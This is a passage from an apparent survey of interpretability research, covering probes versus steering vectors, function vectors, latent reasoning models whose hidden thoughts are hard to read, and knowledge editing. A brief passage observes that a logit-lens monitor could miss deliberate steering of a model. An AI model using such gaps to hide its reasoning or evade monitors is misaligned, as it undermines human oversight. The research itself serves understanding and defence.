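The benchmark took its 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features, which should have favoured this method. But the feature with the matching label detected its concept with an AUROC of only 0.695. Poor labels seem to be the main reason, because the AUROC rose to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best separated the training examples. Steering scores fell slightly with this change, from 0.165 to 0.157.

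These results do not rule out steering with autoencoder features. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B came from the base model, not the instruction-tuned version being steered, and their labels tended to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Researchers have also used autoencoder features to steer refusal in Qwen models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features, and found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. Choosing a feature by its detection score would therefore often select the wrong one for steering.

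### Why the two scores differ

A probe can put most of its weight on numbers that don't affect the model's output. Suppose a state contains one number a that the model uses, equal to the sum of the concept (1 if present, −1 if absent) and 99 unrelated quantities. The state also holds a separate copy of each of those quantities, which the model does not use. The most accurate probe subtracts all the copies from a, which leaves exactly the concept. Its direction therefore has 100 entries of equal size, so adding a vector of length 1 along it changes a by only 0.1 and otherwise changes only numbers that have no effect. The difference in means points along a alone, because the unrelated quantities average out, so adding a vector of length 1 along it changes a by 1.

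Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of what makes a direction effective. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the words associated with it. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't". For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

change ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

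J is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output score changes for a small change in each number of the state. Jv lists how much the push changes the score of each word in the vocabulary. The list r has a 1 for each word associated with the concept and a 0 for every other word. σₚ and Corrₚ are the standard deviation and the correlation across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability.

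The first factor is the direction's *capacity*, which measures how much the push changes the output. It is a standard deviation because raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second is *responsiveness*, which equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.1 when q is 0.01. The third is *alignment*, which is positive if the push favours the concept's words and negative if it favours others.

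Suppose refusal words have a total probability of 0.2, and a push raises each of their scores by 0.5 and leaves the other scores alone. Capacity is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, responsiveness is 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the predicted increase in the total probability is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08. The exact increase is 0.092. If the push raised the scores of all the other words instead, alignment would be −1 and refusal would become less likely.

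A detection AUROC measures none of these three quantities. Two of them depend on both the text and the direction, and the third, responsiveness, depends only on the text. Shafran and Geva measured all three for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

They found that only a few directions have much capacity. To count them, they used the matrix

G = Jᵀ F J

where F describes how the softmax turns small changes in scores into changes in probability. The capacity of a direction v is √(vᵀGv). The eigenvalues λ of G show how the model's sensitivity is divided among directions, and the effective number of directions is (Σλ)² / Σλ². If k directions had equal influence and the others had none, this number would be k. The medians were between 23 and 47 for the four models, or about 1 per cent of the dimensions of the state. Directions from the difference in means had 90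 per cent more capacity than random ones, and probe directions had 38 per cent more.

Responsiveness limits what steering by any direction can do. At strengths that kept the text fairly fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the increase in probability went to words that were already among the model's top 2.5 per cent, so steering mostly shifted probability towards continuations that were already plausible.

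The best direction for a concept also varied between texts. In the early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were almost at right angles. Even in late layers, a direction taken from one text kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment in another. The effect of a push also depended on its position within a text. Shafran and Geva applied a push for "green" in the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". It had 3.2 times more effect on the final prediction at the earlier word "green" than at the last word, "is". Alignment was 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the final "is".

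To test the three factors together, they steered the models on 16,000 passages from the web and compared cases where each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could suppress the concept. For very small pushes, this result follows from the formula, since the effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment adds evidence that the formula is also useful for pushes large enough to change what a model writes.

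### Probes confined to influential directions

If a probe steers badly because it uses directions with little capacity, preventing it from using them should improve its steering. Shafran and Geva averaged G over many texts and over the next few output positions, and kept the 128 directions with the most capacity. They then trained a linear probe as usual, but after every training step they removed any part of its direction that lay outside the span of these 128. They call the result a *causal probe*.

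Its median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for an ordinary probe. The median steering score improved by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama. Most of the information needed for detection was therefore also available along directions that influence the output, but training an ordinary probe does not favour those directions.

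These percentages are relative to ordinary probes, which steer poorly. Causal probes often did about as well as the difference in means, which is much easier to compute and needs no Jacobian. The steering score here covered only the concept and fluency, because the models continued short neutral openings instead of following instructions. The experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation of why probes steer badly than for causal probes as a better steering method.

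### Readable before steerable during training

The studies above tested finished models. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a direction becomes readable and when it starts to affect the output. The Pythia models suit this question because their developers released copies saved throughout training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The models were given four families of simple tasks that each required one specific answer. Some tasks included distracting cues or conflicted with a habit the model had already learned.

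Xun made three measurements on each copy. The first was the AUROC of a linear probe for the target property. The second was the AUROC of the model's own output scores, using the gap between the designated answer and its strongest competitor. For the third, Xun added the probe's direction with a length of 1, recorded how much this gap changed, and compared the change with the effect of random directions:

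z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

The probe reached at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The output scores took much longer to rise. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last of the eight training steps measured. Steering had no clear effect (|z| below 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the right answer. The one clear improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and it had disappeared by step 16,000. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so the single positive result is weak evidence that steering helped.

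At the end of training, the probe's direction had no clear effect at any size, although the paper's title suggests that steering catches up later. Xun also had no untrained model for comparison. The earliest copy had already been trained for 1,000 steps, so the results do not show how much of the probes' almost perfect performance came from training.

Xun also found that the typical size of the state's component along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training, while the effect of steering stayed below 0.11 per cent of that size. Xun takes this as a sign that later layers increasingly ignore the direction. But the push used in this comparison always had a length of 1, so the ratio would shrink as the component grew even if the model stayed just as sensitive to a push. The better evidence is that larger pushes also failed. Results from a repeat on two sizes of another model,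 OLMo-2, pointed the same way, but Xun rated them as weak under rules fixed in advance.

A separate study of the Pythia models found that steering can work before training ends. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by some distracting words and a question about one of the names. They used a probe to predict the correct task from the model's internal state. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed the state away from its answer and towards either the correct answer or the probe's prediction. Each push was half as long as the state vector. The table gives the share of errors that each push corrected.

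| Model | Training step | Towards the correct answer (%) | Towards the probe's reading (%) | Random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

In the smaller model, pushes towards the correct answer already fixed 80 per cent of errors at step 8,000, while pushes towards the probe's reading fixed 61 percentage points fewer. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe reads the correct answer, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61 per cent of these errors. Steering towards the probe's reading failed at that stage largely because the probe gave the wrong target, so those results alone would make steering seem to develop late in this model. In the larger model,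 even pushes towards the correct answer became much more effective later, so the model itself must also have become more sensitive to steering.

Across all questions, including those the smaller model had answered correctly, steering by the probe's reading lowered accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent at step 8,000. At the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent.

The two studies used different tasks and chose the push differently, with the second scaling it to the size of the state. Either difference could explain why Xun found almost no effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found no reliable delay between when probes began to succeed and when the models began to answer correctly. However, the probes were already above the baseline at the first training step tested, so the study could have missed an earlier start. The two studies do not establish that models generally become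 readable before they become steerable.

Later training can also make a direction out of date. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted beforehand fell from 86.4 to 71.4 per cent. A new probe fitted after this training reached 79.2 per cent.

### Function vectors: steering without a readable answer

A direction can also steer a model towards an answer that a decoder fails to find. A *function vector* represents a task, such as naming the capital of a country. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed each vector from prompts with 15 worked examples:

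function vector = average state after correct examples − average state after incorrect examples

Adding this vector to the state on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if more than 10 per cent of the answers were correct. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, its top ten words included the correct one for more than 10 per cent of the prompts.

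| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The lens and steering agreed in most combinations. Nadaf had expected to find answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce, but this happened in only three combinations, all with Mistral. In ten others, steering could produce answers that the lens could not read. The three Mistral cases contradict the paper's claim that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task on every model.

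An abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML includes the figure of 3 of 72 but not 10 of 72. It reports that a tuned lens, which corrects for differences in format between layers, could recover the answer in 1 of 14 cases, and a small neural network could in 5 of 10. The full paper gives the same two fractions, so its tuned-lens check started from more cases than the ten in the table.

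The two tests measure different things, which helps explain the ten cases. A function vector specifies which task to do, and the later layers then work out the answer. Steering usually worked best in the early layers, whereas the lens could read answers only in late ones. When Nadaf applied the lens to the function vectors, it returned meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". A decoder that identified the task instead of the answer would be a fairer counterpart to this kind of steering. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, both tests concern the same concept.

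The scoring may also have widened the gap. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88 per cent accuracy, but the lens placed the correct word in its top ten for at most 5.6 per cent of the prompts at any layer, including the last. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own ranking of possible next words, and a model of this size is unlikely to leave the right city out of its top ten so often after "The capital of France is". The scoring may have checked the lens for a slightly different token from the one the model writes, such as one without a leading space. Steering also counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the first.

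Even the cases that no decoder could read are weak evidence that the information was absent. The small neural network failed on five of the ten, and three of those were about the colours of objects. The colour task has so few possible answers that the network's top ten included the labelled answer 88 to 99 per cent of the time even when Nadaf shuffled the labels. This left hardly any room for a real result to score higher than the control.

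Monitoring tools need to detect when someone has steered a model, and the logit lens's ability to do this varied between models. On the colour task, steering the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens's success rate from 1 to 92 per cent. In the Llama and Gemma models, steering hardly changed the lens's readings on the tasks where the lens had failed before. A monitor based on the logit lens could therefore miss steering.

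### Why successful steering does not prove use

A vector that steers a model well may not be the one the model uses to represent the concept, because many different vectors can have the same effect. If a change u does not affect the output, so that Ju = 0, then v and v + u steer equally well, at least for small pushes. Shafran and Geva estimate that sensitivity is concentrated in a few dozen directions out of several thousand, so many such changes are possible. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, confirmed this in experiments. When they added perpendicular components to steering vectors, the new vectors worked almost as well as the originals.

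Function vectors show the same ambiguity. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Each drives the model's performance on the task, so neither can be the model's only representation of the concept.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out that a direction can carry information about a property and change the output when researchers intervene on it, even if the model never uses it in ordinary runs. This can happen when the direction combines a part that varies with the property but has no effect on the output with a normally inactive part that could affect the output. The intervention activates this second part, which they call a dormant pathway.

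We can build such a case with a model whose state is three numbers, a, b and c. In ordinary runs, a and c are both 1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent, and b is always 0. The model outputs "yes" if 1.5b + c is above zero, so in these runs it relies entirely on c. The direction v points equally along a and b. A probe along v reads the property perfectly because it picks up a. The table shows what happens when we replace the part of the state along v with the same part from a run where the property is present, or remove it.

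| Run | (a, b, c) | 1.5b + c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property absent | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | no |
| Property absent, part along v copied from a "present" run | (0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | yes |
| Property present | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | yes |
| Property present, part along v removed | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.25 | yes |

The direction passes the decoding test, and patching along it flips the output, but the model's ordinary answers depend only on c. The patch changes the output because it sets b to a value that b never has in an ordinary run.

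Ravulapalli and Chadha apply the same caution to their own steering experiments. They do not claim that the unmodified model uses these directions to find its answers.

Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model needs it. In the last row of the table, removing v leaves the output unchanged, which correctly suggests that the model does not need v. But as with any ablation, the output could also stay the same because the model has a second copy of the information. To tell these cases apart, researchers can split the direction into its parts and check each one in ordinary runs. In the example, a changes with the property but has no effect when we alter it alone, and b has an effect but never changes with the property. A direction that the model uses should contain at least one part that both changes with the property and has an effect.

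## Latent reasoning models whose hidden steps look like working

The experiments so far looked for meaning in states that a model computes anyway, but *latent reasoning models* have extra internal states meant to hold intermediate steps. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps in words, before they answer. A latent reasoning model replaces some or all of these words with vectors, called latent thoughts. Nobody can read these vectors directly, so researchers decoded them and found what looked like a search in one model and a list of intermediate results in another. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found similar patterns in models built without the mechanisms proposed to explain the patterns.

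### How a state becomes the next input

An ordinary language model turns its final vector into a word and then feeds that word's vector back in as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which skips the word:

ordinary generation: final state → word → vector for that word → next input

latent thought: final state → next input

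Choosing a word discards everything else in the final state, such as how plausible the other options were. Hao and colleagues argued that a latent thought can represent several possible next steps at once.

Coconut learns in stages. At first it trains on complete written solutions. In stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. By the last stage no written steps are left, and the model answers after a fixed number of latent thoughts. This training favors thoughts that help predict later text, but does not require them to encode the steps they replaced.

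*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network to solve each problem in two ways. As the teacher, the network learns from the written solution, and as the student, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. Training rewards correct text in both roles. It also pulls the student's state at the colon in "The answer is:" towards the teacher's, at every layer. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-2 answered 43.7 per cent of problems correctly with CODI, 44.1 per cent with written reasoning and 19.1 per cent with neither.

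### Signs of search and of a scratchpad

Hao and colleagues found the evidence for search using ProsQA, a task they designed. Each question lists statements such as "Every wug is a dax" and "Every dax is a zup", which form a branching graph, and the model must find a chain that leads to the right category. To examine the thoughts, they stopped the model after k of them, made it continue in words, and measured how likely it was to name each concept it could reach at that point. After the early thoughts, the probability was spread over several concepts, and later it concentrated on those that led to the answer. They compared this to *breadth-first search*, which examines every option one step away before moving on to those two steps away.

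Shen and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to CODI's thoughts, as in the logit lens. If a solution runs 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, the lens may return "2" at one thought and "4" at another. They concluded that decoding makes the model's reasoning transparent. A later study described CODI as alternating between storing a result and computing with it, as if on a scratchpad.

### The same patterns in the controls

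Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), separately on ProsQA and on GSM8k. They also trained matched controls, which serve the same purpose for a training method as control tasks do for a probe. The *control without recurrence* has the same format and training stages as Coconut, but each thought position receives a learned vector that is the same for every question. The model can still compute at these positions, but its final state is not fed back as the next input. The *perturbed control* keeps the recurrence but changes the order of training. Each update has a 30 per cent chance of using a stage other than the current one.

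For the search test, Aswal and colleagues measured how widely the model spread its probability over the candidate concepts, on a scale from 0 (all on one) to 1 (evenly spread), and how often the most probable candidate was correct:

| Thoughts so far | Spread, Coconut | Spread, no recurrence | Spread, perturbed | Correct, Coconut (%) | Correct, no recurrence (%) | Correct, perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
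| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

Coconut shows the reported pattern, in which the spread falls and the share of correct candidates rises. The control without recurrence shows it at least as clearly, so feeding states back can't be the cause. The perturbed control is recurrent, yet its choices get worse with depth. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the order of training.

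Even in Coconut, the early spread is poor evidence that the model is weighing several options. After one thought, the total probability of all the candidates rounded to zero, so the model was very unlikely to name any of them. The rows also cover different sets of graphs, because 461 graphs had at least two candidates at the first depth and only 182 did at the fourth. This affects comparisons down a column but not comparisons between models within a row.

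The scratchpad pattern was not specific to CODI either. In CODI, the lens found an intermediate result from the reference solution in 70 to 75 per cent of problems at every second position, and in less than 1 per cent at the positions in between. Aswal and colleagues forced a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning to run with thought positions, and it showed a weaker version of this alternation (51.6, 7.1, 40.6 and 10.3 per cent at the first four positions). Over all positions, the control without recurrence had the highest rate of decodable results, 62.1 per cent compared with 41.5 for CODI. Of the four models with latent thoughts, this control was the least accurate and CODI the most accurate.

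Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the results appeared in order, with the first step's result at the first position, the second at the second, and so on. In every model, hardly any results still matched by the last positions, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. This test is too strict for CODI, because a model that wrote one result at every second position would fail from the second step onwards, even if all its results were in the right order.

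### Accuracy with and without the thoughts

None of these readings shows whether the thoughts matter for the answer. As a first test, Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts when running the trained models:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts (%) | Graph task, without (%) | Arithmetic, with thoughts (%) | Arithmetic, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no training on the task | 2.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
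| GPT-2, written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Perturbed control | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Without the thoughts in which Hao and colleagues saw a search, Coconut got one more question wrong out of 500 on the graph task, so it did not need them to find the answer. It still did much better than the model trained on written reasoning, which means that whatever it gained from its training does not depend on having the thoughts when it runs.

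Coconut lost 28 percentage points on arithmetic, but part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from losing reasoning done in the thoughts. By the end, Coconut's training no longer included answering without thoughts, and its score of 7.7 per cent is well below the 19.1 per cent that Shen and colleagues report for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly.

The perturbed control improved by 8 points when its latent thoughts were removed. It may have gone back to written reasoning, because its training kept returning to other stages, probably including the first, in which the model writes out every step. Its score of 39.1 per cent is close to the 41.9 per cent of the model trained on written reasoning, as we would expect if it was also writing out its reasoning.

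### Why removal can miss a state that the model uses

A second experiment suggests that the perturbed control uses its thoughts when doing arithmetic, although the removal test alone could be read as showing that it ignores them or that they only get in its way. Aswal and colleagues left the thoughts in place and removed only the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. They found these from the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when each number in a thought changes slightly. Accuracy fell from 30.8 to 9.9 per cent, but only to 28.9 per cent when they removed the same number of random directions.

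The perturbed control thus does better with no thoughts than with intact ones, and far worse with damaged ones. The model's answer depends on the thoughts when they are present, but it has another way to reach an answer when they are absent. Removing a state completely shows whether a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses it when it is present. Researchers have found such redundancy in other language models, where several parts of the network can produce the same behaviour and one takes over when another is missing.

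### Measuring use by patching

To measure influence while the thoughts are present, Aswal and colleagues used activation patching. The *clean* run receives the original question and the *corrupted* run a question with a different answer. The *patched* run repeats the corrupted one with the states at chosen positions copied from the clean run. In each run the model writes its own answer. At every token, they compare its next-token distribution with the clean one using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The score is

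recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

where D is the average divergence from the clean run. As in other patching scores, 1 means full recovery and 0 no effect. A negative score means that the patch moved the output further away.

For Coconut on arithmetic, the corrupted run had an average divergence of 10.157. Patching all the thoughts reduced it to 3.165, so

recovery = 1 − 3.165 / 10.157 ≈ 0.69

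Patching every position of the question instead gives 0.52. The thoughts from the first problem therefore moved the model most of the way back to its original output, even though it was reading a different problem. On the graph task, the same calculation gives about 0.07 for the thoughts and 0.90 for the question, consistent with the finding that Coconut did not need its thoughts there. The perturbed control's thoughts score 0.64 on arithmetic, which confirms that the control was using them even though it did better without them.

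These scores also differ between individual thoughts. When Coconut does arithmetic, each of the first three thoughts recovers about 0.4 and the last recovers only 0.07, presumably because a change to an early thought carries over into the later ones.

### Use as a matter of degree

Earlier researchers asked whether a model uses its latent thoughts or bypasses them. Aswal and colleagues argue that the degree of use varies, and that researchers should measure how strong it is and where in the state it lies. The recovery scores support this view, ranging from almost zero to more than two thirds in the same kind of model, depending on the task.

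They also amplified the sensitive directions instead of removing them. If B is a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new thought is

h′ = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

Setting α to 0 removes the part of the thought that lies along the directions, setting it to 1 leaves that part unchanged, and setting it to 10 makes it ten times as large. In Coconut on the graph task, about a dozen directions account for 95 per cent of the gradient's squared size. Removing them did not change accuracy. Amplifying them by a factor of 50 changed 17.2 per cent of the answers, and a factor of 100 changed 34.4 per cent. Amplifying random directions by the same factors changed 0.3 and 1.2 per cent. Parts of a thought that the model does not need can therefore still affect its answer if they are amplified enough.

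The amplification results are weaker evidence than the recovery scores that the model ordinarily uses these directions. Tenfold amplification changed only 0.2 per cent of the answers, and a thought with a component a hundred times its normal size is unlike anything the model computes by itself. CODI's answers on the graph task hardly changed at any strength. On arithmetic, strongly amplifying random directions often changed at least as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones, so the evidence that particular directions matter there comes from removing them. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can take a model outside its normal range, and that an effect on behaviour is not enough to establish a mechanism.

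### Silent thoughts in chess

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran a similar test on a much larger model and a different task. Qwen3-14B learned to explain chess positions in five written sections and then choose a move. Training in Coconut's style replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for legal moves, and more for better ones. Kshirsagar changed the contents of the four thought positions before and after this last stage and counted legal moves:

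| Contents of the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning, 100 boards (%) | After, 100 boards (%) | After, 1,000 boards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector for all boards | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

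Replacing the thoughts with an average vector or with noise did not significantly change how often the model chose legal moves, even on 1,000 boards. The thoughts were also almost the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, and using the average vector removed even the small differences between them. The information about the board that the model uses to choose legal moves must therefore reach the output by another path.

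Performance collapsed when Kshirsagar replaced the thoughts with zeros. Because the model never receives a vector of zeros in normal use, the collapse shows only that it can't handle this input. If this had been the only test, the thoughts would have seemed essential. Padding tokens, which the model had learned to ignore, also did more damage than removing the positions.

A study of another latent reasoning model, Switch, found a similar order of effects on mathematics problems but drew the opposite conclusion. Kshirsagar reports that substituting zeros lowered accuracy from 100 to 33.3 per cent, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0 points, and substituting random vectors of the same length lowered it by 9.5 points. The loss from random vectors suggests that the content of Switch's latent steps matters to some extent. But the test included only problems that the model had solved using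 those steps, so it could not count any wrong answers that random vectors would have corrected, which might have offset the loss.

Kshirsagar concludes that latent training mainly shapes the model's weights, which agrees with Coconut's results on the graph task. But the chess model is a weak test of what thoughts could contribute to planning. It matched the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, on only 9 or 10 per cent of boards at every stage of training, so there was little good planning for the thoughts to contain. The results also come from a single training run.

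### What changes with model size

Aswal and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times as large as GPT-2 small, and some results held. The control without recurrence again reproduced the search pattern. Removing the thoughts made no difference on the graph task but lowered Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent.

Other GPT-2 results did not carry over to Llama. CODI's regular alternation disappeared. Removing the perturbed control's thoughts no longer improved its performance, and its arithmetic accuracy fell slightly, from 51.7 to 49.4 per cent. With its thoughts, it was the most accurate of the four latent models, yet the lens detected intermediate results at only 9.0 per cent of its positions, compared with 30.7 per cent in a Llama model not trained on the task. Patching Coconut's thoughts on arithmetic recovered only about 0.2, although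 the model clearly depended on them. In GPT-2, thoughts with little influence had tended to stay almost the same from one step to the next, but this relationship did not hold in Llama.

The results change so much between 124 million and 1.2 billion parameters that the GPT-2 figures are a poor basis for predicting how much a larger model would rely on its thoughts. The studies also differ in more than model size. Aswal and colleagues trained each model on a single task with six thoughts, and a general model might depend on its thoughts much more when it can't solve a problem from the question alone. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends causal tests of Coconut and CODI to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. According to Aswal and colleagues, it found that influence was uneven across the steps. Kshirsagar also cites a study of larger models in which the thoughts did carry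 compressed information about the reasoning steps, and the earliest thoughts had the most effect.

The case for matched controls does not depend on model size in the same way. Coconut's search pattern appeared without recurrence in both GPT-2 and Llama, so finding it in a larger model would not by itself be evidence that recurrence produces a search in that model.

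## Edited facts: success on supplied text, failure in free generation

The interventions so far changed an internal state during a single run. *Knowledge editing* instead changes the model's weights, so that the model computes a different state whenever a certain subject comes up. It aims to replace one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without retraining the model. On one set of questions, six editing methods averaged 96.8 per cent success in the usual tests, but only 38.5 per cent when the same edited models had to write their answers without help.

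### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an influential method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. Their search method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching in which random noise corrupts the input. The model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", but loses the answer when noise is added to the vectors for the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then restored one state at a time to its clean value:

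indirect effect = P(correct answer, one state restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

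ROME treats the second weight matrix of such an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The vector that enters W is a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. To edit a fact, ROME averages the subject's key over 50 short texts that end with its name, which gives k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model predict the new answer, and changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

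where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. If we multiply Ŵ by k\*, the fraction cancels and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the table now returns the new value. The effect on other keys is easiest to see if C is the identity matrix. A key at right angles to k\* then keeps its old value, while a key that contains half of k\* moves by half of the change. The real C reduces such interference with common keys.

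On 10,000 facts from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the edited model scored 99.8 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, in one layer at a time, and calculated

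rewrite score = (p after editing − p before editing) / (1 − p before editing)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

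Edits worked at almost every layer tested, which partly explains the weak correlation. The average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. The result still undermines the common practice of treating a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored, because an edit can evidently override a fact from a layer where tracing finds little of it. Meng and colleagues had themselves suggested that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

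Hase and colleagues also tried a task that resembled tracing more closely, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing did predict editing success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

### Four changes to the evaluation

The near-perfect scores come from a test that gives the edited model a lot of help. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared it with the way researchers normally evaluate question answering. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and used editing to correct questions that a model had answered wrongly. Both averages, 96.8 and 38.5 per cent, come from the same edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. The two evaluations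 differ in four ways:

| Part | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone, worded as in the edit | The question after task instructions |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free-running |
| Truncation | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model produces a stop token |
| Metric | Share of matching tokens | Another language model judges the answer |

Yang and colleagues varied these parts separately on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 of the questions. Arranged so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, their results (per cent) are:

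| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Generate freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a judge | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Stop naturally | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

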